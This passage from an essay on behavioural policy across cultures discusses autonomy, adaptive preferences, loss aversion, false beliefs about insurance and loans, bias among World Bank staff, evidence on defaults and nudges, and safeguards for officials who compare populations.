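Psychologists still disagree about whether everyone needs autonomy or whether it benefits only people in Western societies (Chen, Vansteenkiste, Beyers and colleagues, 2013). The evidence seems to favour the first view if autonomy means endorsing one's actions. Pan, Gauvain and Schwartz (2013) cite research linking autonomy in this sense to well-being among Canadians, Chinese Canadians and Singaporeans. How controlling an act feels may also vary from place to place. In *The Chinese Classroom Paradox*,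 Chinese children saw the same teacher behaviour as less controlling than American children did, and children in both countries saw it as less controlling if they felt close to the teacher.

These findings count against using the number of choices people make as a universal measure of welfare. They are a weaker objection to the standard of consumer autonomy, under which a choice counts if the person knows and accepts what influenced it. They also suggest letting people hand a decision to someone they trust. A worker could then let an elder sister pick a pension plan, or refuse to if they distrust her.

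### Excusing a mistake as culture

An official who had read only the American study might let mothers choose for every child in Hong Kong, which would be bad for the children who don't feel close to their mothers. Trying to respect a culture by applying its average to everyone can harm the members who differ from that average.

The pen experiment shows how little we can infer about individuals from an average. Suppose we pick one North American and one Indian student at random. The chance that the North American took their favourite pen and the Indian did not is 0.84 × 0.38, or 32 per cent. The chance of the reverse is 0.16 × 0.62, or 10 per cent. In the other 58 per cent of pairs, both students took their favourite or neither did.

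Differences within a country can also be as large as those between countries. Savani and colleagues mention an American experiment in which working-class European Americans, like the Indian students, did not prefer a pen they had chosen themselves to one an experimenter chose for them. *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (2016) describes working-class people as more sensitive than middle-class people to what others choose. Weinberg and colleagues describe a study of moral judgements in which the differences between social classes were usually larger than those between Brazilians and Americans of the same class.

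The same problem can affect a decision about loss aversion. Suppose population B consists of 80 people with a λ of 2.3 and 20 people with a λ of 0.8, for an average of 2.0. An even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 is worth −40 to each of the 80 and +35 to each of the 20. An official who withheld the gamble out of respect for B's caution would be right about the 80 but would deprive the other 20 of a gamble they want.

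People may also express contentment because they have got used to having little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has adjusted it to a lack of options, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen gives the example of a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. An official who relied on these answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care, even though the widows were a particularly deprived group.

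Loss aversion can make this problem worse. Suppose two people once had 1,000 and now have 600. One has come to see 600 as normal, and the other still compares everything with 1,000. Both weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2.0). An extra 100 is worth 100 to the person who has adapted. For the other, it reduces a loss from 400 to 300, which is worth 200. An official who counts the feeling of loss in full (π = 1) would give the money to the person who has not adapted, although both are equally poor. With π = 0, their claims are equal. Populations adapt at different speeds, so counting the feeling in full could favour those that are slower to adapt.

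However, an official who can call any preference adaptive can overrule any poor person's choices. Adapting may also be sensible, since someone who can't change their income has little reason to stay upset about it. A fairer test is to make the missing option available and see whether people still turn it down. Women who have lived both with and without a clinic nearby can judge its value better than an official or women who have never had one.

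False beliefs are easier to judge, because they cost money whatever a person values. Someone who borrows 100 at 10 per cent a month and ignores interest on interest expects to owe 220 after a year. The actual debt is 100 × 1.1¹², or about 314, even if the borrower's neighbours make the same mistake.

An appeal to culture can hide such a mistake, as in this insurance example. Suppose a farmer in B has a one-in-ten chance of losing a crop worth 1,000 and can insure it for 80. If the farmer feels both the premium and the failed crop as losses, going without insurance is worth −100λ and buying it is worth −80λ. Buying is better at every λ, and its advantage grows with λ. An official who says that people in B refuse insurance because they are unusually loss averse has therefore misunderstood what loss aversion implies here.

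The farmer may refuse insurance because they believe the insurer pays only 70 per cent of valid claims. Refusing would then make sense, since insurance would be worth −80λ − 30λ = −110λ. If the insurer actually pays 98 per cent, insurance is worth −82λ and the false belief costs the farmer an average of 18 a season. If the insurer does pay only 70 per cent, the official is mistaken. Refusing would also make sense if relatives would cover 35 per cent of a failed crop, because going uninsured would then be worth −65λ. The official has to check the insurer's records and ask about the relatives before deciding who needs correcting.

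### Officials make the same mistakes

An official from outside B may not reason any better than the people there. For its *World Development Report 2015*, the World Bank gave its own staff a version of the disease problem. When the wording described gains, 75 per cent chose the certain option, compared with 34 per cent when it described losses. Among the original respondents, the figures were 72 and 22 per cent, so years of policy work did little to reduce the effect of the wording. Staff were also worse at interpreting the same data when it was said to be about minimum wages rather than a skin cream, apparently because many already had opinions about minimum wages.

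The staff also misjudged the beliefs of the people they were meant to help. Forty-two per cent predicted that most poor people in Nairobi would agree that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilisation, but only 11 per cent of the poor people surveyed there agreed. This mistake could lead to either of the risks described above. An official who relied on the prediction instead of asking poor residents might pay for a campaign against a belief that few of them hold, or might cut back vaccination out of respect for it.

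These results weaken an official's claim to know best, but the people affected may still have made mistakes. World Bank staff could design a clear loan contract even though they are swayed by wording themselves, provided that they test it on borrowers rather than rely on their own impression.

Evidence on defaults suggests that at least one tool of behavioural policy works in very different places. When a large American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86 per cent took part, up from fewer than half of comparable staff before the change. In an experiment at a company in Afghanistan, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned whether each employee would save part of their salary by default. The default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50 per cent to whatever employees saved.

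A default that led people to save too much could be just as powerful as one that helped them, so a strong effect doesn't show that a default is good for people. In the Afghan study, employees who had started with the saving default were more likely to choose to save after the experiment ended. They may have discovered that saving suited them, or the default may have changed what they wanted. Either way, their later choices are some evidence that the default was good for them, and better evidence than an official's belief that Afghans ought to save more.

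The wider evidence on nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any, is less encouraging. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which varied little by location. Maier and colleagues then estimated that correcting for journals' tendency to publish successful results would reduce the average to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. So the similar average across countries may partly reflect similar publishing habits. An official in B should run a local trial before relying on that average.

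Knowing how people in a population learn from each other may help an official design such a trial. A British letter that used social norms to encourage people to pay their taxes helped bring in an extra £200 million, and similar letters worked in Costa Rica and Poland. A message about what most people do should work best where people tend to copy the majority. Where they copy those with prestige, recruiting a respected local figure may work better. Where most people don't pay, an accurate message about the majority could lead even fewer to pay.

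*Cultural evolutionary public policy* (Muthukrishna, 2020) notes that campaigns against harmful traditions such as female genital cutting have had mixed success and have sometimes backfired. Studying how such customs spread might help later campaigns produce change from within. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes this kind of applied work as in its infancy, with little empirical research so far. Better knowledge of a culture would make a policy more effective without showing that its aim is right, since an official could use the same knowledge to spread a useful vaccine or another culture's taste for risk.

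### Safeguards that both sides could accept

People who fear imposition and people who fear excusing error can agree on much, because both object to officials who act on untested assumptions. Both could accept that an official should correct false beliefs about odds, prices and contracts in every population, including the official's own. If a bank must show borrowers in B the total they will repay, it should do the same for borrowers in A. Critics of imposition might add that the explanation should use terms familiar to the borrowers. Their opponents have no reason to object, since people can't act on a figure they don't understand.

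Officials who compare two populations should apply the same test of error to both and publish the results for each. If a gap between sellers' and buyers' prices counts as a mistake in Mumbai, it must count as one in Chicago. Officials would probably hesitate to adopt a test that they or their neighbours often fail, so they would be less likely to call a choice irrational just because it is unfamiliar. The rule also prevents them from excusing an error in the other population that they would correct at home.

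Both sides have reason to ask people individually and in private, including those with the least power. A village leader who tells an official that "our people don't borrow" may be describing a shared value, or may be speaking for young women who would like a loan. Reporting how many people hold each view, instead of only an average, protects those who disagree with the majority. It also makes it harder for an outsider to dismiss the majority's view by citing one local person who agrees with the outsider.

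Where people still differ after learning the facts, a voluntary policy that is easy to opt out of is the natural compromise. In the invented population of 100, offering the gamble to everyone would make the 20 people who want it better off by a total of 700, while imposing it would leave the other 80 worse off by a total of 3,200. An official could ask beforehand whether people accept the policy itself. Surveys by Sunstein and colleagues found majority support for most nudges in most of the countries they studied, but clearly less in Japan, Denmark and Hungary, so officials would need to ask in each country. Asking again a year later would show whether people still approve of the policy after living with it.

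These safeguards work less well when one person's choice harms another. A mother who arranges genital cutting for her daughter may know the medical facts, share her neighbours' values and stand by her decision after long thought. This is evidence that her preference is genuine, but her daughter bears the injury. An official defending the custom would still need a reason why the mother's preference should settle what happens to her daughter's body.
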